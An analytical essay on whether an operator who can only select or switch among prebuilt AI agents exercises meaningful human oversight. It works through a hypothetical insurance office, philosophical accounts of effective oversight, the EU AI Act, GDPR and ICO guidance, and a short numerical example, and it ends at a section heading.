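# Whether choosing among prebuilt AI agents counts as meaningful human oversight

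## An operator who can only choose which agent runs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person deciding each one. For example, it might read a customer's email, look up the account, issue a refund and close the ticket. Governments and companies often ask for human oversight of such systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines this oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Most writing on the subject describes an overseer who writes the agent's instructions, approves its steps or corrects its output.

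Some overseers have much less control. Their organisation buys several finished agents from outside firms, and the person responsible for the work chooses which one runs and can later replace it with another. She cannot retrain an agent, set its goals, change its settings, or approve or reverse its individual actions. This raises the question of whether she oversees the agents or only appears to.

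The maker of a *prebuilt* agent has fixed its behaviour, and the operator (the person or office responsible for running it) cannot retrain or edit it. The operator chooses from a set of agents called the *menu*. *Selection* means choosing an agent from the menu before it starts work, and *switching* means replacing the running agent with another from the menu. Oversight limited to selection and switching is *selection-level oversight*. Some operators also have the *option to run none*, which means stopping every agent and doing the work another way or not at all.

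### An insurance office with three agents

For example, an insurance office might buy three agents, A, B and C. Each can check claims against the policy and decide whether to pay them, at a rate of 1,000 a day. A manager picks which agent runs. She gets a summary at the end of the day but never sees an individual claim.

Suppose A starts refusing valid claims for storm damage. The manager cannot tell A to read the storm clause differently or pay the people A has turned away. She can only replace A with B. B may read the storm clause correctly but misread the one on stolen bicycles, and she has to accept all of B's behavior to get the part she wanted. She also has no reason to act until something in a summary looks odd, and by then A has finished at least a day's claims.

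An operator who can only choose which agent runs is an idealisation, but parts of that situation are common in practice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents from public documents, and nine of them let users pick the underlying model from several providers. On many business platforms, staff set up an agent in advance, and an incoming email or a change in a database then triggers it without human involvement. The business that deploys such an agent cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, one of whom worked with agents that another team had set up and thought that team had probably picked the model too. That developer lacked even the choice of model, but could still write prompts.

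GitHub's *Pick your agent* describes a real menu. Subscribers to the code-hosting service can hand a programming task to Copilot, Claude or Codex, or give it to several of them and compare the results. They also write the instructions and review the output as a draft, so they hold far more than a choice. The administrators above them come nearer to the bare case, since they define which agents and models the organisation permits and need never touch the work itself. (Even selection can pass to a machine: GitHub's documentation offers an "Auto" setting that picks the model on the user's behalf.)

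Ordinary users of coding agents still decide what to do and, less often, how to do it, while the insurance manager decides neither once she has picked her agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, in which a classifier attributed each meaningful decision to the person or to the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and about 20% of those on how to do it.

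### Choosing beside the other means of influence

People can influence an agent at several points, and the means differ in how small a thing they can change.

| Means | When it acts | Smallest thing it changes | In the insurance office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Before the maker delivers the agent | A tendency, across all later work | The maker teaches A to read storm clauses |
| Setting goals and instructions | Before a task or between tasks | One task or one rule | "Pay small storm claims without a photograph" |
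| Approving single actions | Just before the action | One action | The manager signs off each refusal |
| Overriding | During an action or after it | One action or decision | She pays a claim that A refused |
| Stopping | While the agent works | One run, or on some systems every agent at once | A halts and the claims pile up |
| Selection | Before work starts | A whole agent | She picks A on Monday |
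| Switching | After work has started | A whole agent, from then on | She puts in B on Wednesday |

Training and selection both affect every decision that follows, but a maker can use training to try to correct a single fault, while the manager can only choose a whole agent. Her influence over storm claims therefore depends on whether some agent on the menu happens to handle them better.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers overseeing their agents in at least four ways: settings and standing instructions beforehand, joint planning, watching the agent work, and reviewing what it had done. Choosing the agent comes before all of these. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a third mode of human involvement, distinct from live monitoring and periodic audit, that recent work has begun to explore. One version equips a system with guardrails before it is deployed. The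 insurance manager also acts before deployment, but instead of writing guardrails, she picks among those that three vendors chose to build.

At least in the office, the manager switches agents late because the summary arrives late. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into layers, with real-time correction of single outputs in one (a radiologist fixing an error in a particular patient's report) and slower, systemic intervention in another. Switching belongs with the slower kind. The delay is tolerable where somebody can repair the earlier mistakes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that review after the fact is insufficient for irreversible actions, including financial transactions, if the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Later review is probably enough when an agent wrongly refuses a claim for a new bicycle. It is not enough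 when the claim is for emergency surgery, because switching agents the next morning protects only later patients.

Evidence on approving single actions suggests that finer control is not always better oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in this result. Yet users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people push back more when the decisions are fewer and larger.

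A manager who chooses an agent once a month may well think harder about the choice than a developer does about the sixtieth request of the afternoon. But an agent's name on a menu doesn't show what the agent is about to do, as a plan would. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that what overseers see depends on their position: someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a small error in carrying it out, and someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The insurance manager sees neither the plan nor the steps.

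Even people who can redirect a running agent sometimes have to start over. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting a straying agent did not correct it, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and begin again. This resembles switching agents, except that the developer could change the prompt for the new run.

### Where the chooser fits among the five user roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user.

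- An operator makes the plan and calls on the agent for help with parts of it. (The word is narrower here than in its everyday sense, in which the insurance office operates its agents too.)
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and can pause the agent to request changes, but may have no way to take direct control.
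- An approver comes in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature.
- An observer can read logs of the agent's activity and has a single control, an emergency off-switch that shuts all of it down.

The insurance manager is closest to an observer, since she makes no plan, gives no feedback and receives no requests, but the fit is poor. Unlike an observer, she can replace A with B and keep the claims moving. However, if the company requires that some agent always be running, she has no off-switch, and a daily summary gives her less information than a log of actions would. She may not even count as a user, since the paper uses that word only for whoever issues the initial request, and in her office the claims come from policyholders.

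The five roles describe a user working with a given agent, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats the level of autonomy as a decision for that agent's developer. But the manager chooses an agent before she takes on any of these roles. If A asked for approval of every large payout while B and C ran unattended, picking A would make her an approver, and picking B would make her an observer with another agent available. She would then be choosing how much oversight to have, which might matter more than any difference in how the agents interpret a policy. In the bare case, all three agents run unattended, so she doesn't have that choice.

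### Four versions of the arrangement

How much the manager can do depends on whether she may switch during use and whether she has the option to run none. Together these give four arrangements:

- One choice before use, without the option to run none. She picks A in January, and A decides claims until December.
- One choice before use, with the option to run none. She may decline all three agents in January, or shut A down in June and hand the claims to staff, but she cannot bring in B.
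- Switching during use, without the option to run none. Any morning she may replace A with B or C, but one of the three must be running.
- Switching during use, with the option to run none. Any morning she may replace the agent or send the claims to staff.

In the most restrictive arrangement, the manager still receives summaries after January but can't act on them. If she can switch agents, she can act on what she learns, but only by choosing another of the agents on offer. If A, B and C all misread the storm clause, switching won't fix the error. If she can also choose to run none of them, she doesn't have to accept any of the three. That option has a precedent in European policy. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, the EU's 2019 expert guidelines on trustworthy AI describe three kinds of oversight. A human-in-the-loop can intervene in every decision cycle, a human-on-the-loop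 helps with the design and monitors the system in use, and a human-in-command oversees the system as a whole, including its wider effects and the decision whether to use it at all.

The option to run no agent is useful only if something else can do the work. *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lets users turn an AI component on and off during use. One of its examples is a Baidu minibus that switches to manual driving when the staff member on board brakes. CSIRO notes that with the AI off, performance depends heavily on the rest of the system. The minibus has someone on board to take over, but an insurance office that dismissed its claims staff when it adopted agents could run none only by leaving 1,000 claims a day undecided.

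Some products also make it difficult to stop an agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. They found none for four agents that run autonomously, and on some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. They worked from documents and did not test the products, so an undocumented switch may exist. Even when an agent can be stopped, it may leave work unfinished. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) distinguish interruption, which pauses or stops an agent, from takeover, in which the user assumes control of the task. They ask whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step. Switching agents raises the same problem. When B replaces A at noon, somebody has to decide what happens to the claims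 that A had half decided, and the manager has no means of doing so herself.

### Less risk, and someone to answer for it

By one common standard, the insurance manager does not have meaningful oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) holds that such oversight requires people to be able to monitor agents in real time and override their actions where necessary, and the manager can do neither. But the paper also doubts that this is practical when agents act at superhuman speed and scale, and it warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may fail as well. If people often can't have all these controls, it matters what they can do with fewer.

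"Meaningful" covers two demands here. One is that choosing reduces risk, meaning that fewer valid claims are refused or fewer false ones paid than if the manager had no choice. The main conditions philosophers and lawmakers have set for this are that the overseer can change the outcome and knows enough to change it in the right way. Having a control does not by itself meet these conditions. Zhu and Cai count it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and it would be a similar error to treat the ability to switch from agent A to agent B as proof.

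The other demand is that choosing makes the chooser answerable. If agent A refuses a valid claim, the policyholder should be able to fairly hold the manager to account for picking A.

An arrangement can meet either demand without the other. If software like GitHub's "Auto" setting picked the day's agent well, fewer claims would go wrong, even though no manager had chosen anything. Now suppose the manager chooses agent A, but all three agents share a fault that no summary reveals. The company can point to her when the complaints come in because she signed the form that put A to work, but choosing another agent would have made no difference.

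## What philosophers and lawmakers require of meaningful oversight

The insurance manager picks among agents A, B and C but cannot instruct or correct them. Whether her choice reduces risk and whether it makes her answerable look like separate matters, yet one philosophical account gets both from nearly the same list of conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk, and ask what a person would need in order to achieve it. (They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.) They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she has all four of the following:

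- *Causal power*: she can make a difference to the relevant part of the world, and above all to the risk.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out. Someone badly short of sleep lacks this, and so may someone whose job is so dull that her mind cannot help wandering.
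- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who overrides a university's admissions software to keep out applicants of colour fails here, however much power and knowledge he has.

How fully an overseer must meet each condition depends on the job. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button. For someone overseeing software that recommends applicants to an admissions committee, it may be enough to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the maker. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the thresholds open, so their test is whether someone is effective enough for a particular job.

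They rule out mere observers and anyone who has only *pseudo-options*, choices that seem to influence the system but make no relevant difference, such as pressing a broken stop button. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line for fun, still counts as real because the line would stop.

With a menu of agents, whether switching is a real option or a pseudo-option depends on the fault. Suppose agent A wrongly refuses storm claims. If agent B reads the storm clause correctly but mishandles claims for stolen bicycles, switching to B is a real option, though an unattractive one. If B misreads the storm clause exactly as A does, switching is a pseudo-option for storm claims, even though the control works and the screen shows that B is now running.

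The option to run no agent can likewise be a real option against fraud but close to a pseudo-option against wrongful refusals. In an office that has dismissed its claims staff, shutting A down stops it from paying fraudulent claims, but it also leaves valid storm claims undecided, which hardly helps the policyholders.

### How the four arrangements fare

The arrangements differ most in causal power and in what the manager has to know.

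| Arrangement | Causal power | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|
| One choice before use, no option to run none | Over the differences among A, B and C, in January only; after that she is an observer | Which agent is best, before any of them has handled her office's claims |
| One choice before use, with the option to run none | The same in January, plus the power to end A's work on any later day | Which agent is best, and later whether A does worse than her staff would |
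| Switching during use, no option to run none | On any day, over any fault that at least one other agent lacks | Whether B or C would do better at the work A is getting wrong |
| Switching during use, with the option to run none | The same, plus faults that all three share, if staff can take over | How A compares with B, with C and with her staff |

Whether the manager has *enough* causal power depends on how one describes the risk. None of the four arrangements lets her stop the office from wrongly refusing one particular family's claim on Tuesday once A has it, because she never sees the claim. But she can do a lot about the risk that the office will wrongly refuse a tenth of all storm claims this winter, if she can switch agents and some agent on the menu reads the clause properly. People who disagree about whether choosing an agent counts as oversight may simply have different risks in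 mind.

Epistemic access does not require perfect knowledge. If a manager has learned from a competent test that B reads the storm clause correctly, she knows enough to act, even if she doesn't know how B works inside. Comparing A with her own staff is probably easier than comparing it with B, since she knows the staff's work and B has never decided a claim for her. Switching to B would teach her some of what she is missing, because she could compare its summaries with A's, but B would be deciding real people's claims while she learned.

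Self-control hardly varies across the arrangements. A manager who must run at least one agent has one fewer option, which reduces her causal power, but she can still follow through on her remaining options. An occasional choice is also unlikely to exhaust her, though reading two hundred unremarkable summaries in a row might.

The manager's intentions don't depend on the arrangement either, but bad ones do more damage here than in most oversight jobs. If her bonus rises as payouts fall, she may pick A because it refuses storm claims, and that one choice then governs 1,000 decisions a day. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must guard against unfair hiring but also invite only the most promising candidates. They also suggest that overseers who must report every override may stop overriding when they doubt they could explain why. A company creates the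 same pressure if it requires a memo for each switch but not for keeping A.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. An effective overseer is then a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Suppose all three agents share a fault that no summary or test reveals. The manager who picked A is not morally responsible for the resulting refusals, whatever form she signed, since she had neither the power to prevent them nor the knowledge. If she knew that B was better and kept A for the sake of her bonus, she is fully responsible and still a bad overseer. The account also lets several people share responsibility, so the executive who put together the menu may carry some of it. (Sterz and colleagues warn against reading legal liability off any of this, because the law defines responsibility differently from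 one field to another.)

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from control instead of risk. Their account grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, but they also intend it for self-driving cars and other civilian systems. They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobe who accepts that he ought to go into the street to help someone, but cannot, fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second condition, because those reasons are somebody else's.

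Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. That gives them two conditions, both necessary for meaningful human control:

- *Tracking*: the system responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may justly hold her to account for them.

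Tracking requires that a system's behaviour would change to match if the facts or people's reasons were different. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it had, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A claims agent could go wrong in the same way. If most of last year's false claims happened to have short descriptions, an agent that rejected claims with short descriptions would have a fine record without tracking whether claims were valid.

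After a flood, the insurer decides to pay small claims without a photograph. An office that could instruct its agent would tell it to do this, and the agent would comply. The manager can only look for an agent on the menu that happens not to ask for photographs. If she had one choice in January and must keep an agent running, no later change in her reasons has any effect. If she can shut A down but not replace it, she can act only on a reason strong enough to justify the shutdown. If she can switch agents, she can change the service when her reasons change, but only to what another agent on the menu already does.

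However, the reasons need not be the manager's, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept those of designers, lawmakers or anyone else with a proper place in the chain. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the account depends more on how well the machine's behaviour matches, and varies with, its controllers' reasons than on a causal link between controller and machine. An agent whose maker had faithfully built in insurance law might therefore satisfy tracking even if nobody had chosen it. A manager who finds a good agent on a menu deserves credit for that, but the maker is responsible for most of the tracking.

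Tracing is easier for the chooser to satisfy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a general point from a defence of military commanders' decisions to deploy autonomous weapons, that a person can be in control without being close to the outcome in time or space. However, they doubt that commanders understand the weapons well enough in practice. If closeness is not required, a choice made in January could satisfy tracing in all four arrangements, as long as the manager had properly studied the agent.

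Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, reads the condition more strictly. He discusses Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit and killed by an Uber self-driving car in 2018. He argues that arbitrarily naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not have achieved tracing, because the responsible person needs the right training and a system that makes it feasible to act on the responsibility. On that reading, a manager who can neither switch nor stop after January would fail the condition from then on.

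A choice can satisfy tracing while the system fails tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept being held accountable for the result. That person understood the method and chose it, even though a coin doesn't respond to reasons. Suppose agents A, B and C at the insurance office all decide storm claims by the length of the description. The manager reads the test reports, understands this, knows that policyholders will blame her, and picks A because it is the cheapest. Every refusal leads back to a person who understood the agent and her own role, but the system fails tracking because whether a claim is valid makes no difference to whether A pays it.

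(Had she picked A precisely because it refuses valid claims, tracking would arguably hold after all, with the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say as much about a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. On their account a system can be under meaningful human control and do wrong.)

It may seem harsh to blame the manager if she had to run one of the three agents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a well-known case in which a captain makes a man called Jim choose one prisoner to be shot, and will have them all shot if he refuses. They cite the philosopher Frances Kamm, who holds that responsibility goes back to the captain because he set up the dilemma. Likewise, if the manager must run one of three bad agents, responsibility for that menu goes back to whoever required the office to always run one. If she could have declined all three,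 much more of the responsibility stays with her.

The manager also has a duty before she starts. Van den Hoven had argued earlier that a pilot should check the cockpit before entering it, or have someone else check, to be sure it will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and the system later won't let him avoid a collision, his responsibility goes back to the skipped check. The manager's equivalent is to ask, before her company signs anything, whether she will be able to switch, how quickly, and to what. Makers also have a duty not to make these questions unreasonably hard to answer.

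Tracing can also fail because no single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility it requires. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Buying finished agents from outside firms seems likely to create the same split, with vendors who understand the product and managers who take responsibility for it.

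### Whether choosing before use is only procurement

A critic could object that choosing a prebuilt agent is just a purchase, and that a hospital that picks one scanner over another has not overseen any scans. Several definitions of oversight support this objection. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Participants defined human oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. One working group held that design, training and organisational conditions are not themselves oversight, though effective oversight requires them.

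Sterz and colleagues define oversight slightly more broadly, as supervision by a person who typically has authority to influence the system's operations or effects. Their examples are intervening during a run, reversing faulty decisions and adjusting parameters. They exclude engineering decisions, even when the overseer makes them. They also acknowledge their paper is more helpful for judging whether oversight is effective than whether something counts as oversight.

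Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, instead reserve "control" for operational measures, taken before or during use, that prevent failures. They use "oversight" for policy, governance, audits before deployment, and review after the fact. By their definition, a manager who chose an agent based on such an audit would have carried out some oversight before the agent ran.

The label depends partly on which glossary is used, but under either one the overseer has to be able to act on what she finds. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures indispensable to all oversight, and note that oversight meant to prevent failures ultimately needs some form of control. A manager who gets one choice and can't choose to run no agent may well detect A's failure in February, but she then has no control to use. The critic is right about that arrangement, because the manager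 only buys an agent and then watches it.

With switching, the manager watches the service while it runs and changes which agent runs based on what she sees. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) counts replacing or rectifying a malfunctioning system as a way for human operators to control performance. The Dagstuhl group on hiring platforms similarly put oversight at two levels, the algorithm's overall performance and the individual matches between jobs and applicants. It considered interventions as far-reaching as retraining or redesigning the system. The insurance manager works only at the level of overall performance, but that still counts as oversight.

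A manager who can switch agents still does only part of a supervisor's job. Tsamados and colleagues reproduce a standard list of what a human supervisor of automation does: plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor, intervene, and learn from experience. The manager monitors and learns, but she doesn't teach, and she can intervene only by replacing the agent, whereas the supervisor on the list can take over or give the machine a new goal. The option to run no agent matters even if she can't switch, because shutting A down in June is plainly an intervention during operation.

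### Voters, boards and employers

If choosing among prebuilt agents were only procurement, much of what people call control over other people would be procurement too. Voters can't edit a candidate, but they can pick one from a ballot and may remove the winner later, and most people regard this as the public's main means of controlling a government. Company boards appoint and dismiss chief executives without doing their work. Employers hire adults whose characters they had no part in forming. In the literature on boards, Manheim and Homewood found a definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". By that definition, selecting an agent initiates action and switching to another terminates it. A defender of choosing might add that agents are in one respect easier to choose than people, because the office can run A, B and C on last year's claims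 before committing to one, which voters can't do with candidates.

It's a good argument, but the people in these examples can do more than choose. An employer who dislikes how a clerk reads the storm clause will normally tell the clerk to read it differently, and dismissal comes much later, if at all. Boards set strategy and budgets. Voters have the least power to instruct, since representatives can ignore letters and break promises, so elections are the closest of the three cases to choosing from a menu.

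People who are chosen can also be asked for their reasons. Kozlovski separates *accountability* (being a fit target for blame or praise) from *answerability* (being in a position to explain or justify what was done). In his example, a personnel executive called Herbert can explain why he turned down a candidate because he interviewed and ranked the candidates himself. The insurance manager can explain why she picked A. But she can't explain why A refused a particular claim and has no means of asking it, so the policyholder has someone to blame but perhaps nobody who can explain the refusal.

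The threat of dismissal probably matters more than either of these, since it often works without anyone being dismissed. A politician who fears losing the next election behaves differently before it, and a clerk who could lose her job reads the clause with more care. A prebuilt agent's behaviour is fixed, so the prospect of replacement doesn't improve how A handles storm claims. But if A's vendor loses contracts over bad storm decisions, it may correct how the next version reads the clause. This takes longer and works only if the vendor finds out why it lost the business and cares about customers of this size.

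Finally, elections and hiring are usually open to new candidates to some degree. Dissatisfied voters can back a newcomer or run themselves, and an employer can advertise the job again. But the manager can choose only among the agents that three vendors built and her company bought.

In an election without any of these things, the ballot would be a closed list, and the winners would never hear from their constituents, explain a vote or care about re-election. People would still want such elections because they could remove a bad government, but few would say they controlled what the government did. A manager who can switch agents but must always run one is in roughly this position. If the manager can choose only once and must run an agent, the choice is closer to appointing someone for a fixed term with no power of recall.

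The analogy therefore supports a narrower claim than its defenders want. The power to remove is worth having, but it does not provide the influence that voters and employers get from instructing, questioning and deterring. A company could recover some of that influence through its contracts, for instance by requiring vendors to explain failures and allowing new vendors to be added to the menu, which would make the analogy fit better. Boards are also an imperfect model because, according to Manheim and Homewood, the management researchers Cullen and Brennan showed that boards cannot accomplish control, monitoring and oversight all together.

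### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The comparison here assumes that the three claims agents are high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text current to 27 July 2026, requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people assigned to oversee it do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

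| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What a chooser can manage |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | She can learn the limits from good documents and tests; a daily summary allows only coarse monitoring |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | She can meet this with training |
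| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She can interpret a summary, but she never sees a single decision |
| 4(d) | Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can withdraw an agent if she may switch or run none; she can never override or reverse a decision |
| 4(e) | Intervene in the operation, or interrupt it so that the system halts in a safe state | She can do this with the option to run none, if the agent stops safely |

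Clause 4(b) is the easiest to satisfy and the least useful on its own. It requires that the manager be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't guarantee she will notice when A goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues find the clause out of place because this bias is only one of many psychological problems an overseer may have.

Much depends on 4(d), and its wording is open to argument. Because the abilities it lists are joined by "or", a lawyer for the company could say that the manager needs only the power to stop using A, not the power to reverse its decisions. An opponent could reply that the clause requires the ability "in any particular situation", and the manager cannot withhold A from one difficult claim without withdrawing it from all of them.

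The clause refers to "the high-risk AI system" in the singular, so it is unclear how it applies when a manager can switch between agents but can't choose to run none. If A, B and C are three systems, replacing A with B is a decision not to use A. If the office's claims service is one system with three interchangeable parts, the manager can't avoid using it. The text leaves the same question open for 4(e), because replacing A stops A but not the service.

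A single choice before use, without the option to run no agent, fails on any of these readings. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar, pointed out at the Dagstuhl seminar that oversight under the Act has to take place during use and requires the ability to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output. A manager with only that single choice can do neither. A manager who can choose to run no agent can reasonably argue that she satisfies 4(d) and 4(e), even if she can't switch agents. Her case is weaker on 4(a) and 4(c), the clauses that Sterz and colleagues match to epistemic access. They also note that Article 14 doesn't cover understanding a system's inputs. This omission is serious for the manager because, if she never sees what policyholders submitted, she can't tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one, however well she understands A's reports.

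The qualification about proportionality may help her where mistakes are small and easy to repair. But Article 14 also ties oversight measures to the system's risks and level of autonomy, and an agent that decides 1,000 claims a day unattended is highly autonomous. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. Choosing among agents could not satisfy that rule, however varied the options, although the law may waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

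Operators do not have to meet these requirements yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in effect since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will eventually have to decide what "effective" oversight means in individual cases. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, warns that oversight as the Act now conceives it could remain an illusion of control unless the conditions for meaningful oversight are made explicit. It recommends moving from reactive approval towards control built into an organisation's structure. A well-run menu of prebuilt agents might be one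 part of that structure.

### Automated decisions about people

Data protection law sets a stricter test because it applies to each decision about a person, not to the system as a whole. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 to a fine of 825 million euros against Uber. The UK has rewritten its own version, with effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. UK law now expressly defines a decision as "solely" automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

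Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) requires. A person should review each decision while the review can still affect the outcome, have the authority and discretion to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The guidance mentions the denial of insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant, so refused claims may well fall under these rules.

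The insurance manager fails this test in all four arrangements. The ICO says that designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a real person and so cannot change a specific outcome. The same reasoning applies to selecting an agent, even though selection comes later than design. Switching agents comes later still, but it changes how future claims are handled without the manager considering any one of them.

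The manager probably could not use an example in the ICO's guidance to argue that by picking A she adopted A's rules as her own. In the example, a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, its software accepts or rejects cards accordingly, and the ICO treats the decision as the human's. That software applies a simple rule that a person has set, whereas A evaluates each claimant's information and reaches a judgement. The manager did not set A's rules and most likely could not state them.

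People with far more power than someone choosing among prebuilt agents have also failed the test for meaningful oversight. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on its inquiries among employers who use automated recruitment tools, most of whom believed that their tools merely supported human decisions. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager, though trained to review all the scores, only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button. It also says that specialists are not meaningfully involved just because they help configure the scoring models.

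EU guidance similarly requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture. Reviewers must have the "authority and competence" to go against the system's recommendation, as the ICO summarised the position in 2019.

The insurance office's arrangement can still be lawful if it fails the test, but extra rules then let policyholders ask for human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision. The ICO quotes the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, as saying that the person who intervenes must have the "authority and capability to change the decision". The manager cannot be that person, because she has no power over individual claims. Her company can limit her to choosing agents only if it employs somebody else who can overturn a refusal.

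The British rules are in force, but guidance on them from the regulator, the ICO, is still a draft. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that the draft covers tools from outside vendors as well as those built in-house, and that it will feed into a statutory code of practice. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator has been clearer about responsibility. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports its warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously. The company keeps that duty even if a named manager chose the agent.

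## What choosing can and cannot achieve, worked out mathematically

We can partly calculate how much causal power the insurance manager has and how much she can know. Mathematicians have long studied choosers who can only pick among fixed options, often calling these "bandit" problems (after slot machines), and much of what they proved applies to her. Agents A, B and C still decide 1,000 claims a day. Since the manager never sees a claim herself, suppose that an auditor checks some of the decisions and tells her how many valid claims each agent wrongly refused. The formulas below are real, but the office's figures are invented.

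### The best schedule the menu allows

Suppose agent A wrongly refuses 6% of storm claims and 1% of all other claims. Agent B wrongly refuses 1% of storm claims and 3% of the others, and agent C does worse than both on every kind of claim. The office receives 1,000 claims a day. Storm claims make up 800 of these on the 65 stormy days each year and 100 on the 300 calm days.

| Which agent runs | Wrongful refusals on a stormy day | On a calm day | In a year |
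|---|---|---|---|
| A every day | 50 | 15 | 7,750 |
| B every day | 14 | 28 | 9,310 |
| B on stormy days, A on calm ones | 14 | 15 | 5,410 |

Switching with the weather does much better than keeping either agent all year. But no schedule gets below 5,410. Whichever agent the manager picks, a stormy day brings at least 14 wrongful refusals and a calm day at least 15, and the yearly total follows by addition. (If one day's work affects the next, say because refused customers apply again, she has to compare whole schedules instead of single days. She still ends up with one of the schedules on offer, so she can't beat the best of them.)

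Sending every storm claim to B and all other claims to A would cut the total to 3,650, but she doesn't have the power to direct individual claims. If her company tolerates only 1,000 wrongful refusals a year, none of these three agents will meet that limit.

### What it costs to find the best agent

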